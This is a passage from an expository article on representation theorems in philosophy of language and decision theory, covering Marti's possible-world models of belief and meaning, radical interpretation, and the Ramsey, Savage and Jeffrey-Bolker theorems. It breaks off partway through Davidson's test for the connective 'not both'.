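# Representation theorems for belief and meaning: from accepted sentences to possible-world models

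## Belief, meaning and the sentences a speaker accepts

A representation theorem for belief and meaning states that a speaker's pattern of accepting some sentences and not others meets certain conditions if and only if a model of a certain kind, made up of the speaker's beliefs and the meanings of the speaker's sentences, would generate exactly that pattern. Decision theorists have long used theorems of this form to derive probabilities and utilities from choices. Marti (2016) proved the fullest set of such theorems for language in *Interpreting Linguistic Behavior with Possible World Models*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam.

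The theorems address a circularity in working out what a speaker believes and what their words mean. Suppose a traveller is standing in the rain next to someone who says "Pui pui", in a language the traveller has never heard. If the traveller knew that "Pui pui" means that it is raining, the remark would show that the speaker believes it is raining. If the traveller instead knew what the speaker believed on many different occasions, and found that the speaker sincerely said "Pui pui" on just those occasions when they believed it was raining, that would be good evidence about what "Pui pui" means. But the traveller knows neither the meaning nor the beliefs. The words might mean that it is raining, or that it is dry (if the speaker is wrong about the weather), or something unrelated to the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* concludes that an interpreter has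 to work out the beliefs and the meanings together.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the problem its modern form in 1960, under the name radical translation. He imagined a linguist trying to learn a language that no outsider knows, with no interpreter and no related language to help. A rabbit runs past, a local says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess. The linguist tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions, with and without rabbits, and noting whether the local assents or dissents. Which words mean yes and no is also a guess, which the linguist checks by repeating the speaker's own remarks and seeing which word comes back. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, these assents and dissents are the only evidence, partly because the linguist starts from nothing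 and partly because Quine held that meaning contains nothing beyond what observable behaviour can show. He concluded that the evidence never settles the translation. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, and a rival dictionary with "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" fits every yes and no equally well. He also held that there is no fact about which dictionary is right.

Donald Davidson, Quine's student, turned the task into radical interpretation and used the sentences a speaker holds true as evidence. David Lewis let the interpreter use every physical fact about the speaker. Marti uses the same kind of evidence as Davidson, but represents beliefs and meanings with possible worlds, which none of these earlier accounts of radical interpretation had done.

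### Worlds and beliefs

A possible world is a way things might be, specified for every fact that matters in the case at hand. It need not be a whole universe. Marti's running example has two facts in play, whether it is raining and whether there are raindrops on a certain window, and three worlds:

| World | Is it raining? | Are there drops on the window? |
|---|---|---|
| w | yes | yes |
| v | no | yes |
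| u | no | no |

W is the set of all three worlds. It has no world with rain and a dry window, because Marti treats that combination as irrelevant to the example.

A proposition is the set of worlds at which something is true. The proposition that it is raining is {w}, the proposition that there are drops on the window is {w, v}, and the proposition that it is not raining is {v, u}. A proposition P implies a proposition Q when every world in P is also in Q, written P ⊆ Q. Here rain implies drops because {w} ⊆ {w, v}. This implication comes entirely from the choice of worlds, since nothing in logic connects rain with drops.

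The belief set B is the set of worlds compatible with everything the speaker believes. The speaker believes P if B ⊆ P, that is, if P is true at every world in B. If B = {w}, the speaker believes that it is raining and that there are drops on the window. If B = {v, u}, the speaker believes that it is not raining and has no view about the drops, which are there at v and absent at u. If B = W, the speaker has no view on either fact alone, but believes that if it is raining, there are drops on the window, because that holds at all three worlds. If B is empty, the speaker believes everything, including contradictions, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

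This is a considerable idealisation. If B ⊆ P and P ⊆ Q, then B ⊆ Q, so the speaker believes everything that any of their beliefs implies, whereas real people often miss implications. The idealisation keeps the model simple, because a single set can represent all of a person's beliefs. But that set covers only the facts that the modeller has built into the worlds. The three-world example does not settle whether the speaker believes there is an umbrella in their bag, and the modeller would need more worlds to represent that belief.

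### Meanings and acceptance

Many philosophers use the word "proposition" both for what people believe and for what sentences express, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* explains. The meaning function I, which Marti calls an interpretation function, assigns each sentence the proposition it expresses. Let p be the sentence "It is raining" and q the sentence "There are raindrops on the window". For a speaker of English, I(p) = {w} and I(q) = {w, v}. But a radical interpreter at first knows p and q only as sounds or marks, and another speaker's meaning function might map p to {u} or to all of W.

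Marti takes the worlds as already understood, described in the interpreter's own language, and uses the function to record what the speaker's sentences mean. This reverses the usual approach in the logic of belief, where logicians take the sentences as already understood and use such a function to describe which facts hold at which worlds.

Sentences can be left whole, as p and q are, or the interpreter may have a hypothesis about which words in the language do the work of "not", "and", "or" and "if". In that case the meanings of compound sentences follow from those of simple ones. With φ and ψ standing for any sentences:

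- I(¬φ) = W \ I(φ), the worlds where φ is false
- I(φ ∧ ψ) = I(φ) ∩ I(ψ), the worlds where φ and ψ are both true
- I(φ ∨ ψ) = I(φ) ∪ I(ψ), the worlds where at least one of them is true
- I(φ → ψ) = (W \ I(φ)) ∪ I(ψ), the worlds where φ is false or ψ is true

"It is not raining but there are raindrops on the window" is then ¬p ∧ q, and its meaning is {v, u} ∩ {w, v} = {v}. Marti has to assume the hypothesis about these connecting words from the outset, and admits to having no idea how an account of interpretation could discover them. The analysis stops at whole sentences, so the question of what the word "gavagai" refers to does not arise. "Lo, a rabbit" and "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" express the same proposition if no world in W has a rabbit without its parts or the parts without the rabbit.

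Lewis insisted in 1970 that specifying a speaker's meaning function is separate from explaining why the speaker has that function rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the way an anthropologist can describe a community's table manners without explaining how the community came to have them. Radical interpretation is concerned with the explanation, for which the interpreter needs observable evidence.

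In Marti's account, a speaker accepts a sentence if they are disposed to assert it sincerely or would say yes if someone put it to them as a question. Marti does not analyse acceptance further and assumes that the interpreter knows which sentences the speaker accepts. This assumes a fair amount, because the interpreter has to be able to tell sincere assertions from lies, and a speaker may accept many sentences that they never have reason to utter.

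The acceptance principle ties all this together: a speaker accepts a sentence if and only if the speaker believes the proposition it expresses. In symbols,

the speaker accepts φ if and only if B ⊆ I(φ).

A simple possible world model is a triple (W, B, I), and the linguistic behaviour it generates is the set of all sentences φ for which B ⊆ I(φ). In the model with B = {w, v} and the English meanings, the speaker has noticed the drops on the window but cannot tell whether it is still raining. They accept a sentence exactly when it is true at both w and v.

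| Sentence | Worlds where it is true | Does the speaker accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| p | {w} | no (false at v) |
| q | {w, v} | yes |
| ¬p | {v, u} | no (false at w) |
| p → q | {w, v, u} | yes |
| q → p | {w, u} | no (false at v) |
| ¬p ∧ q | {v} | no (false at w) |

If p and q are the only sentences in the language, the behaviour is {q}. Not accepting a sentence is different from denying it. Here the speaker accepts neither p nor ¬p because they are uncertain about the rain.

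It is easy to calculate the accepted sentences from B and I, but the interpreter has to work from the accepted sentences back to B and I. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes the interpreter as facing too many unknowns, and the formula B ⊆ I(φ) has two, B and I. Suppose the traveller knows only that the speaker accepts "Pui pui". In a model with B = {w} and I(Pui pui) = {w}, the speaker thinks it is raining and says so. In a model with B = {v, u} and I(Pui pui) = {v, u}, the speaker thinks it is *not* raining and says so. Both models satisfy the acceptance principle and generate the accepted sentence. The traveller needs more information to choose between them, and accounts of radical interpretation differ a good deal over what information the interpreter may have.

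### Logical consequence and theories

The conditions in the theorems use a few notions from logic. A sentence is a logical consequence of a set of sentences if it is true wherever all of them are true, for every choice of worlds and every meaning function. This is stricter than implication within one model. In the example, p implies q because {w} ⊆ {w, v}. But q is not a logical consequence of p, because if the two sentences swapped meanings, p would be true at v and q would be false there. The sentence p ∨ q does follow from p, whatever p and q mean.

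In logic, a theory is a set of sentences that contains all its logical consequences. If the sentences a speaker accepts form a theory that includes p, they also include ¬¬p, p ∨ q, ¬p → q and infinitely many others.

A complete theory is a consistent theory that contains, for every sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. A speaker with B = {w} accepts a complete theory, since every sentence is either true or false at w. The speaker with B = {w, v} does not, because they accept neither p nor ¬p.

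### Five steps and three tests

Marti develops a series of accounts of interpretation, from very simple to fairly elaborate, and builds each of them in the same five steps.

1. Choose a class of models. The simplest are the triples (W, B, I), and richer models add structure to the beliefs or to the meanings.
2. Define linguistic behaviour, which is the data. It may be one set of accepted sentences, or one set for each of several situations.
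3. Give the rule that links a model to the behaviour it generates. This is always some version of the acceptance principle.
4. Decide what the interpreter may know beforehand, such as some of the speaker's beliefs or the meanings of some expressions.
5. Prove a representation theorem, which gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a behaviour to be interpretable. A behaviour is interpretable if some model of the chosen class, consistent with the interpreter's prior knowledge, generates exactly that behaviour.

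Most presentations of decision theory take the same approach, with choices between acts as the data and the maximisation of expected utility (the value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) in place of the acceptance principle. Everything before the theorem is definition or assumption. The theorem then shows how restrictive those assumptions are by stating the conditions a speaker's behaviour must meet for any model of the chosen kind to fit it.

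Whether the theorem's conditions are acceptable is a matter of judgement, and Marti judges them by three requirements. One, the variety requirement, is that an account should be able to interpret any linguistic behaviour a speaker might plausibly show. The theorem helps test this, because the models are too restrictive if one can describe a believable speaker who violates its conditions. Something similar happened in decision theory, where experiments showed that people's choices violated the classical axioms and theorists looked for other models.

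The determinacy requirement is that at most one model should fit a given behaviour. Marti applies it loosely, without defining when two models count as the same, and faults an account only when it leaves nearly all the beliefs or nearly all the meanings undetermined. This tolerance is a substantive choice, since philosophers have disagreed about how much indeterminacy is acceptable. Quine took the inevitable indeterminacy as a reason to doubt that a science of meaning was possible. Lewis suggested that a complete account would leave no indeterminacy, whereas Davidson accepted that some would always remain and did not consider this a defect.

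The little-input requirement limits the interpreter's prior knowledge to what a radical interpreter could actually have. Even the most radical of Marti's accounts assumes that the interpreter knows the speaker's perceptual beliefs, which come from perceiving the surroundings. An observer who sees someone walk through the rain and get wet can conclude that this person believes it is raining, without understanding a word they say. This is enough for the traveller to rule out the model with B = {v, u}, in which the speaker of "Pui pui" thinks the weather is dry.

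It is hard to satisfy all three requirements at once. More refined models of belief and meaning can help a modeller cover more speakers, but they usually also increase the number of models that fit each speaker. The modeller can reduce that number by letting the interpreter know more in advance, but the little-input requirement limits how much the interpreter may know.

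## Deriving probabilities and utilities from choices

Beliefs and desires together produce a choice, so an interpreter of choices also has two unknowns. Suppose a person has no preference between 30 euros for sure and a ticket that pays 100 euros if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it does not. Decision theorists explain this with a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a utility function u, which measures how much the person values each outcome. If the person maximises expected utility, then

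u(30) = P(rain) · u(100) + (1 − P(rain)) · u(0).

Setting u(0) = 0 gives P(rain) = u(30) / u(100). If utility is linear in money, so that u(x) = x, the person's credence in rain is 0.3. If each extra euro matters less than the last, as with u(x) = √x, their credence is √30 / √100, or about 0.55. So the same indifference fits someone who thinks rain is unlikely and someone who thinks it is more likely than not.

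### Ramsey's method

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out in 1926 how further choices could separate the two. He began with a proposition whose truth makes no difference in itself to how good an outcome is, and called such a proposition ethically neutral. For most people, a coin landing heads is an example. The interpreter offers the person two tickets. One pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails, and the other pays nothing on heads and 100 on tails. If the person prefers 100 to nothing but has no preference between the tickets, then with h as the credence in heads,

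h · u(100) + (1 − h) · u(0) = h · u(0) + (1 − h) · u(100).

This simplifies to (2h − 1)(u(100) − u(0)) = 0. Since u(100) and u(0) differ, h must be 1/2. The interpreter has found a credence while knowing nothing about the utilities except that they are unequal.

The coin can now measure utilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* derive, if a person has no preference between "a on heads, d on tails" and "b on heads, c on tails", then u(a) − u(b) = u(c) − u(d), because the two halves cancel. Suppose the person values 25 for sure exactly as much as a coin ticket for 100 or nothing. Then the step from 0 to 25 is worth as much to them as the step from 25 to 100. (With linear utility, the sure amount would have been 50.) If u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, further questions of this kind might give these results:

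| Sure amount | Coin ticket of equal value to the person | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 or 0 | 0.5 |
| 56.25 | 100 or 25 | 0.75 |
| 39.06 | 56.25 or 25 | 0.625 |
| 31.64 | 39.06 or 25 | 0.5625 |

The utility of 30 and the person's credence in rain both lie between 0.5 and 0.5625. More tickets would narrow the range to about 0.55.

Ramsey's method requires ethically neutral propositions, that is, propositions whose truth doesn't matter to the person in itself. Even the outcome of a coin toss may not qualify, because someone who has boasted that they will call the toss correctly cares how the coin lands. In *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott (2017) proved a Ramsey-style theorem that doesn't require such propositions.

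### Savage's theorem

Ramsey sketched his axioms but never gave a full proof. The American statistician Leonard Savage proved much the same result from different axioms in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and his theorem became the version best known in economics.

Savage starts from states, consequences and acts. A state settles what the agent is uncertain about and cannot control, such as the weather. A consequence is an outcome the agent cares about. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, going out without an umbrella is the act that yields a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it does not. An event is a set of states, just as a proposition is a set of worlds.

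The data are the agent's preferences between acts, and Savage places six conditions on them:

1. The agent can compare any two acts, and the preferences are transitive: whoever likes g at least as much as f, and h at least as much as g, likes h at least as much as f.
2. If two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states make no difference to which act the agent prefers. This is the sure-thing principle.
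3. The agent ranks consequences in the same order whichever state obtains.
4. If the agent would rather stake a prize on rain than on heads, the same holds for any other prize.
5. There are at least two acts between which the agent is not indifferent.
6. If the agent prefers g to f, the states can be divided into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing the consequence of either act there, however drastically, would not reverse the preference.

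If an agent's preferences meet these conditions, there are a probability function P and a utility function u such that the agent likes g at least as much as f exactly when U(f) ≤ U(g), where

U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

summed over all the states s. The conditions are sufficient but not all of them are necessary. An agent who distinguishes only three states can maximise expected utility perfectly well and still violate the sixth.

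Savage derives the probabilities before the utilities. An agent who would rather win 100 if it rains than win 100 if a coin lands heads considers rain more likely than heads. Because both bets offer the same prize, its utility doesn't affect the comparison. To measure the agent's credence in rain, the interpreter can use ten tosses of the coin, which have 1,024 possible sequences, and find that the agent considers each sequence equally likely. If the agent would rather bet on rain than on a set of 307 of these sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 308 than on rain, their credence in rain lies between 0.2998 and 0.3008. Once the probabilities are known, every act can be treated as a lottery with known odds, and Savage could use an earlier theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern to derive the utilities.

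The probability function is unique. The utility function is unique up to its scale and zero point, so if u fits the preferences, a · u + b also fits them for any positive a and any b. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes, but if one temperature difference is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that this uniqueness holds only if a consequence has the same utility in every state. Suppose Savage's theorem gives an agent a credence of 0.3 in rain. An act that pays x in the rain and y in dry weather then has expected utility 0.3 · u(x) + 0.7 · u(y). But this equals 0.5 · 0.6u(x) + 0.5 · 1.4u(y), so the agent might instead consider rain and dry weather equally likely and care less about money when it rains. The third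 axiom does not exclude this, because 0.6u and 1.4u put the consequences in the same order. No choice among Savage's acts could distinguish the two descriptions.

The obvious remedy is to include the weather in the consequences, so that they distinguish "100 euros on a rainy day" from "100 euros on a dry day". But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every function from states to consequences, including one that yields "100 euros on a rainy day" in a state where the day is dry. Nobody could perform such an act, and it is hard to see how anyone could have preferences about it. Later work reduces the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu showed in 2018 that essentially Savage's result needs only two constant acts, each of which yields the same consequence in every state. Others have built the states out of the agent's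 own language instead of taking them as given.

### Preferences between propositions

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided impossible acts in another way. In his theory of 1965, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the theorem, the agent ranks propositions by how welcome it would be if they were true. Acts are simply propositions that the agent can make true. With finitely many worlds, and with V(w) for the value of the world w, the desirability of a proposition A is

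des(A) = Σ P(w given A) · V(w),

summed over the worlds in A. It is the average value of those worlds, weighted by how likely each would be if A were true.

The price of this change is that preferences no longer determine the probabilities. Bolker's theorem concerns an infinite domain in which every possible proposition divides into smaller ones, but three worlds are enough to show what happens. Let Ada and Ben each consider a good world, a middling one and a bad one:

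| World | Ada's credence | Ada's value | Ben's credence | Ben's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 2/3 |
| middling | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| bad | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

Ada considers the good and bad worlds equally likely, while Ben considers the good one three times as likely as the bad one but dreads the bad one more. They nevertheless rank every proposition in the same order. "Good or bad", for instance, has desirability 0 for both of them, the same as "middling". Ben's credence in each world is Ada's multiplied by 1 + V/2, where V is the value she assigns to that world, and his value for it is V divided by the same amount. A proposition with desirability d for Ada therefore has desirability d / (1 + d/2) for Ben, which increases with d.

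Ada and Ben disagree even about which of two things is more likely, and in Bolker's setting this is unavoidable. The notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cite a 1964 result that probability functions on such a domain are identical if they order all propositions alike. So any two different probability functions that fit an agent's preferences must order some propositions differently. The ambiguity disappears if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, but it is a strong assumption that someone's hopes and fears are unlimited. Donald Davidson later built on Jeffrey's theory because sentences can express the propositions that agents rank in it.

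### When an axiom fails

If choices violate a necessary axiom, no probability and utility functions of the required kind fit them. Daniel Ellsberg described a famous case in 1961. In a version from a comment on *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, an urn holds 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, since they know how many balls are red. They would also rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue", since they know that 200 balls are green or blue. If they maximise expected utility, the first preference requires P(red) > P(green). The second requires P(green) + P(blue) > P(red) + P(blue), which implies P(green) > P(red), so no credences satisfy both, whatever the prize is worth.

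In the choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, the odds are known. There are 100 numbered lottery tickets, one of which will be drawn, and the prizes are in millions:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. But A and B differ only on tickets 1 to 11, where A is the same as C and B is the same as D. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

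One could conclude that these people are irrational, though many of them stand by their choices after hearing the argument. One could also say that the table describes the consequences badly, because winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than winning nothing in a gamble that was always likely to fail. This saves the axiom, but it requires distinguishing consequences more finely, which adds to the impossible acts. It also weakens the theory as a tool for interpretation, because hardly any choice can count against the model if the interpreter may redescribe the consequences whenever a choice does not fit. Many psychologists instead concluded that people do not maximise expected utility. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found reliable violations in choices like Allais's and proposed prospect theory, which combines outcomes with probabilities by a different rule.

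### Whether the derived attitudes are the agent's own

Even when every axiom holds, the theorem establishes only that the agent behaves as if they had certain credences and utilities. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed how to represent the same preferences without probabilities. He replaced each credence p with 9p + 1, so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. A credence of 0.3 in rain becomes 3.7, and a credence of 0.7 in dry weather becomes 7.3. These numbers violate the laws of probability because they add up to 11, while certainty is 10. The agent then follows a different rule, which multiplies the utility in each state by the new number, adds up the results, and subtracts the sum of the utilities. With linear utility, the ticket for 100 if it rains scores 100 · 3.7 + 0 · 7.3 − 100 = 270. The sure 30 scores 30 · 3.7 + 30 · 7.3 − 60 = 270. The agent is indifferent, as before,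 and the new rule also agrees with expected utility about every other act.

Zynda's example weakens the argument that rational people must have probabilistic credences, because the axioms do not favour one rule over the other. The example matters less to an interpreter, who can convert the new numbers back into the old ones much as one converts Fahrenheit to Celsius. The agent who cares less about money in the rain poses a more serious problem, because the two descriptions of that agent differ on whether rain is less likely than dry weather.

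Meacham and Weisberg take the objection further, observing that a cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller without being one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers the course that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, Savage's theorem would assign him his old credences and utilities. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) looks for another starting point for the same reason: nothing in such a theorem indicates that the probability function it constructs must match the agent's degrees of belief.

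The functions must be connected to the person somehow, and Meacham and Weisberg argue that every proposed connection fails. If the connection is an empirical claim about people, the evidence is against it. Many shoppers will cross town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. One can always invent a utility function that fits these choices, perhaps by adding a love of bargains, but then utility is just whatever part of preference belief does not explain. If the connection is a definition, evidence cannot refute it, but it implies that people who violate the axioms have no degrees of belief. A definition would also make it pointless to advise anyone to maximise expected utility, since everyone with degrees of belief and utilities would already be doing so.

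The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek raised the opposite objection in 2007, using the example of a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes. The monk violates the fifth axiom, so we can't infer anything about the monk's beliefs from the monk's choices. Yet the monk could surely think that rain is more likely than snow.

Defenders of the theorems reply that beliefs and desires just are whatever best explains behaviour. Ramsey had already described the degree of a belief as, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced this psychological reading with one on which probability is a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility. The notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia are more cautious, conceding that the derived functions need not match the agent's actual attitudes but holding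 that inference to the best explanation favours treating the functions as the causes of the agent's preferences.

An appeal to the best explanation gives a reason to reject Zynda's rule, which subtracts a sum of utilities for no apparent purpose. The appeal is less reliable when the value of money might depend on the weather. An umbrella seller who earns a lot on wet days may really care less about an extra 100 euros then, and an interpreter who always chose the simpler utility function would get the seller's beliefs about the weather wrong. The appeal also gives no special reason to prefer expected utility theory, since prospect theory explains many actual choices better.

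A defender can say that there is no fact about Holmes's attitudes beyond what the best interpretation assigns him, and so no hidden Moriarty if he goes on protecting Adler. But beliefs and desires also show in fear, anger and conversation. If Holmes were delighted to hear that Adler had come to harm, the best interpretation would have to take account of his delight as well as his choices. The monk needs similar treatment. *Betting against the Zen Monk* (Elliott 2019) answers this example on behalf of accounts that tie degrees of belief to preferences. One way to answer it is to identify a belief by its typical effect on people's choices, even if it doesn't have that effect in the monk. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it gives up the idea that we can read each person's attitudes off their own choices.

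Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, goes further and argues that choices radically underdetermine beliefs and desires even in an ideally rational agent. On this view, the theorems only appear to show otherwise because of how they represent choices. Savage's data already contain a good deal of interpretation. For example, an observer who sees someone put on a jacket must know what the person expects the jacket to do before the observer can describe the movement as choosing one act over another.

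### From choices to accepted sentences

Marti models the theory of interpretation on decision theory, and most of the parts correspond:

| Decision theory | Interpretation of speech |
|---|---|
| choices between acts | accepted sentences |
| probability function | belief set B |
| utility function | meaning function I |
| maximisation of expected utility | acceptance principle |
| known: what the agent expects each act to lead to | known: what the speaker believes from perception |
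| axioms on preferences | conditions on linguistic behaviour |

Utility corresponds to meaning because each combines with belief to produce behaviour. If someone who dislikes getting wet leaves the house in a rain jacket instead of a pullover, they probably expect rain. But if they chose the jacket because they love its colour, we can't infer from the choice that they expect rain. The traveller had the same difficulty with "Pui pui".

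Putting on the jacket is evidence of the person's beliefs about rain only if they know which garment they are putting on. Decision theorists therefore assume that the interpreter already knows some of the agent's basic beliefs about the surroundings. Marti makes a similar assumption about perceptual beliefs.

However, the two theories use different notions of belief. Decision theorists need degrees of belief because an agent weighs the strength of a belief against the strength of a desire. In Marti's belief set, a speaker either believes a proposition or does not. A person who thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet may take the jacket while sincerely accepting "It is not going to rain". By the acceptance principle, this person believes that it will not rain, but takes the jacket because of a small remaining credence in rain.

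Accepted sentences can also reveal beliefs where choices cannot. The Zen monk has no preferences, but might still say yes when asked whether rain is more likely than snow. Marti considers it an advantage that acceptance leaves out the speaker's reasons for talking. But the interpreter still has to find out what the monk's words mean.

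## Davidson: interpretation from sentences held true and preferred true

Davidson worked on decision theory at Stanford in the 1950s before he turned to the philosophy of language. As Lepore and Ludwig explain in *Davidson*, he learned from decision theory that formal conditions on a few simple concepts can define a rich structure, which has no bearing on the world until someone applies it to data. In papers of 1973 and 1974 he applied this lesson to speech, taking as his simple concept holding a sentence true, which is much the same as acceptance in Marti's sense. An interpreter can know that someone holds a sentence true without knowing what it means or which belief it expresses. Davidson later changed the data to preferences about which sentences are true.

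### Theories of truth

Davidson's interpreter is not looking for a function from sentences to sets of worlds. The goal is a theory of truth, a finite list of axioms from which one can derive the conditions under which any sentence of the language is true. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski had shown how to build such theories for formal languages. Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, gives one for a small piece of French:

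1. "Marie" refers to Mary.
2. "Jean" refers to John.
3. A name followed by "dort" is true if and only if what the name refers to is sleeping.
4. A name, "aime" and another name are true together if and only if what the first name refers to loves what the second refers to.
5. "Ce n'est pas le cas que" followed by a sentence is true if and only if that sentence is not true.
6. Two sentences joined by "et" are true if and only if both of them are true.

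It follows that "Ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if it is not the case that John loves Mary. Philosophers call a sentence of this form a T-sentence. Axioms 5 and 6 apply to their own results, so six axioms cover infinitely many sentences. Davidson thought any account of a learnable language had to work like this, since people with finite minds understand sentences they have never encountered.

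The axioms do not assign each word an object as its meaning. Davidson thought that such objects did nothing to "oil the wheels of a theory of meaning". If "Theaetetus" stands for a man and "flies" for the property of flying, the pair is still only a list, and the theory needs a rule to turn it into something true or false. With a rule like axiom 3, the theory no longer needs the property. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to do without possible worlds for similar reasons.

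But a theory can get every truth condition right and still get the meanings wrong. For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green, because both halves of that statement are true. Davidson first answered that a theory with this consequence would also imply that "That is white" is true of green things, which anyone could refute by pointing at snow. In 1976 critics found an example that survives this test. If we change axiom 3 so that "Marie dort" is true if and only if Mary is sleeping and the earth moves, every consequence of the theory is still true, because the earth does move. Davidson then relied on the idea that T-sentences are laws, which must also hold in circumstances that never arise. This excludes "and the earth moves", but not "and 2 + 2 = 4", which could not have been false.

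Sets of worlds have the same limitation. If W contains a world where the earth stands still, "Mary is sleeping" and "Mary is sleeping and the earth moves" express different propositions. But "Mary is sleeping" and "Mary is sleeping and 2 + 2 = 4" express the same proposition, because they are true in the same worlds. In *What Is the Role of a Truth Theory in a Meaning Theory?*, Ludwig concludes that a truth theory gives someone the meanings only if they also know that its axioms use correct translations. His example is a Welsh word that is correctly translated as "triangle" but not as "trilateral", although both English words apply to the same figures in every possible world.

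### Holding belief steady

In an example from Davidson's 1973 paper, a man named Kurt says "Es regnet". The interpreter moves from observation to truth conditions through three statements:

1. Kurt, who speaks German, holds "Es regnet" true on Saturday at noon, and it is raining near Kurt on Saturday at noon.
2. Speakers of German hold "Es regnet" true at a given time if and only if it is raining near them at that time.
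3. "Es regnet" is true when a speaker of German says it at a given time if and only if it is raining near them at that time.

The first is an observation. Many more like it, together with dry days on which nobody holds the sentence true, support the second by ordinary induction. But the third does not follow from the second because, as with "Pui pui", the sentence might mean that it is dry, and the speakers might always be wrong about the weather.

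Davidson closes the gap with the principle of charity. If Kurt is mostly right about his surroundings, he believes that it is raining when it is, and a sentence he holds true at just those times probably expresses that belief. In the formula B ⊆ I(φ), charity supplies B on each occasion, at least for the weather, and the interpreter solves for I(φ). The interpreter collects many such T-sentences, looks for axioms that imply them, and uses the axioms to predict which other sentences Kurt will hold true.

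Charity allows Kurt some mistakes. Suppose he sees water running down the window and holds "Es regnet" true, not knowing that a gardener has turned on a sprinkler. Either he has a false belief about the weather, or the sentence means only that water is falling outside. If he stops holding the sentence true as soon as he sees the sprinkler, the false belief is the better explanation. The interpreter keeps adjusting the beliefs and meanings assigned to Kurt together until the theory fits the whole record as well as it can.

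Davidson held that interpretation requires charity, because an interpreter who found a speaker wrong about nearly everything would have no reason to think they had identified the speaker's beliefs at all. He concluded that anyone who speaks a language must be largely right about the world, which would rule out much traditional scepticism.

### Why Davidson turned to preferences

Whether a speaker holds a sentence about rain true varies with something the interpreter can see, but this is not the case for sentences about viruses, whose meaning depends heavily on what the speaker would count as evidence for them. To find this out, an interpreter has to see how the speaker's confidence in one sentence changes with their confidence in others. Holding true does not come in degrees, so Davidson came to think it was too limited a basis for a theory of meaning.

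The theory of meaning needs degrees of belief, which decision theory can supply. But the experimenter usually describes the options in words and assumes that the subject understands them the same way, so the usual method of measuring degrees of belief already assumes meanings. Davidson wanted a single theory that would yield beliefs, desires and meanings without assuming any of them. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1980), in *Donald Davidson i Uppsala*, report that he lectured at Uppsala that year on "Toward a Unified Theory of Meaning and Action". Davidson (1990) returned to the project in *The structure and content of truth*, and a version of the argument appears in *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* (2004).

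The basic data are preferences that one sentence rather than another be true. Kurt might prefer "Die Sonne scheint" to be true rather than "Es regnet", and an interpreter could know this without understanding either sentence. The interpreter cannot use Ramsey's tickets, because recognizing that a sentence describes a bet requires understanding a good deal of the language. Jeffrey's theory is more suitable, because it needs no bets and its calculations depend only on how "not", "and" and "or" build some propositions out of others. If the interpreter can find Kurt's words for these, she can leave every other word uninterpreted for the moment.

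### Finding "not both"

Davidson applies Jeffrey's formula to sentences. If P(s and t) = 0 and P(s or t) is not 0, then

des(s or t) = [P(s) · des(s) + P(t) · des(t)] / [P(s) + P(t)].

With "not s" in place of t, the denominator is 1 and

des(s or not s) = P(s) · des(s) + P(not s) · des(not s).

The left side is the desirability of a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever happens. Learning a tautology is neither good news nor bad, so Jeffrey gives it the value 0. Therefore s and "not s" cannot both be better than a tautology or both be worse. For example, someone who would be glad to learn that the sun will shine tomorrow cannot also be glad to learn that it will not.

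This restriction on preferences mentions only negation and a tautology, and "not both" is enough to define each of them. Let ↑ be an unknown expression that joins two sentences. If it means "not both", then s ↑ s means "not s". And for any sentence p, p ↑ (p ↑ p) means that p and "not p" are not both true, which is a tautology. Davidson lets p be t ↑ u, so that the test sentence, X, is (t ↑ u) ↑ ((t ↑ u) ↑ (t ↑ u)). The speaker's preferences must then meet two conditions for every s, t and u:

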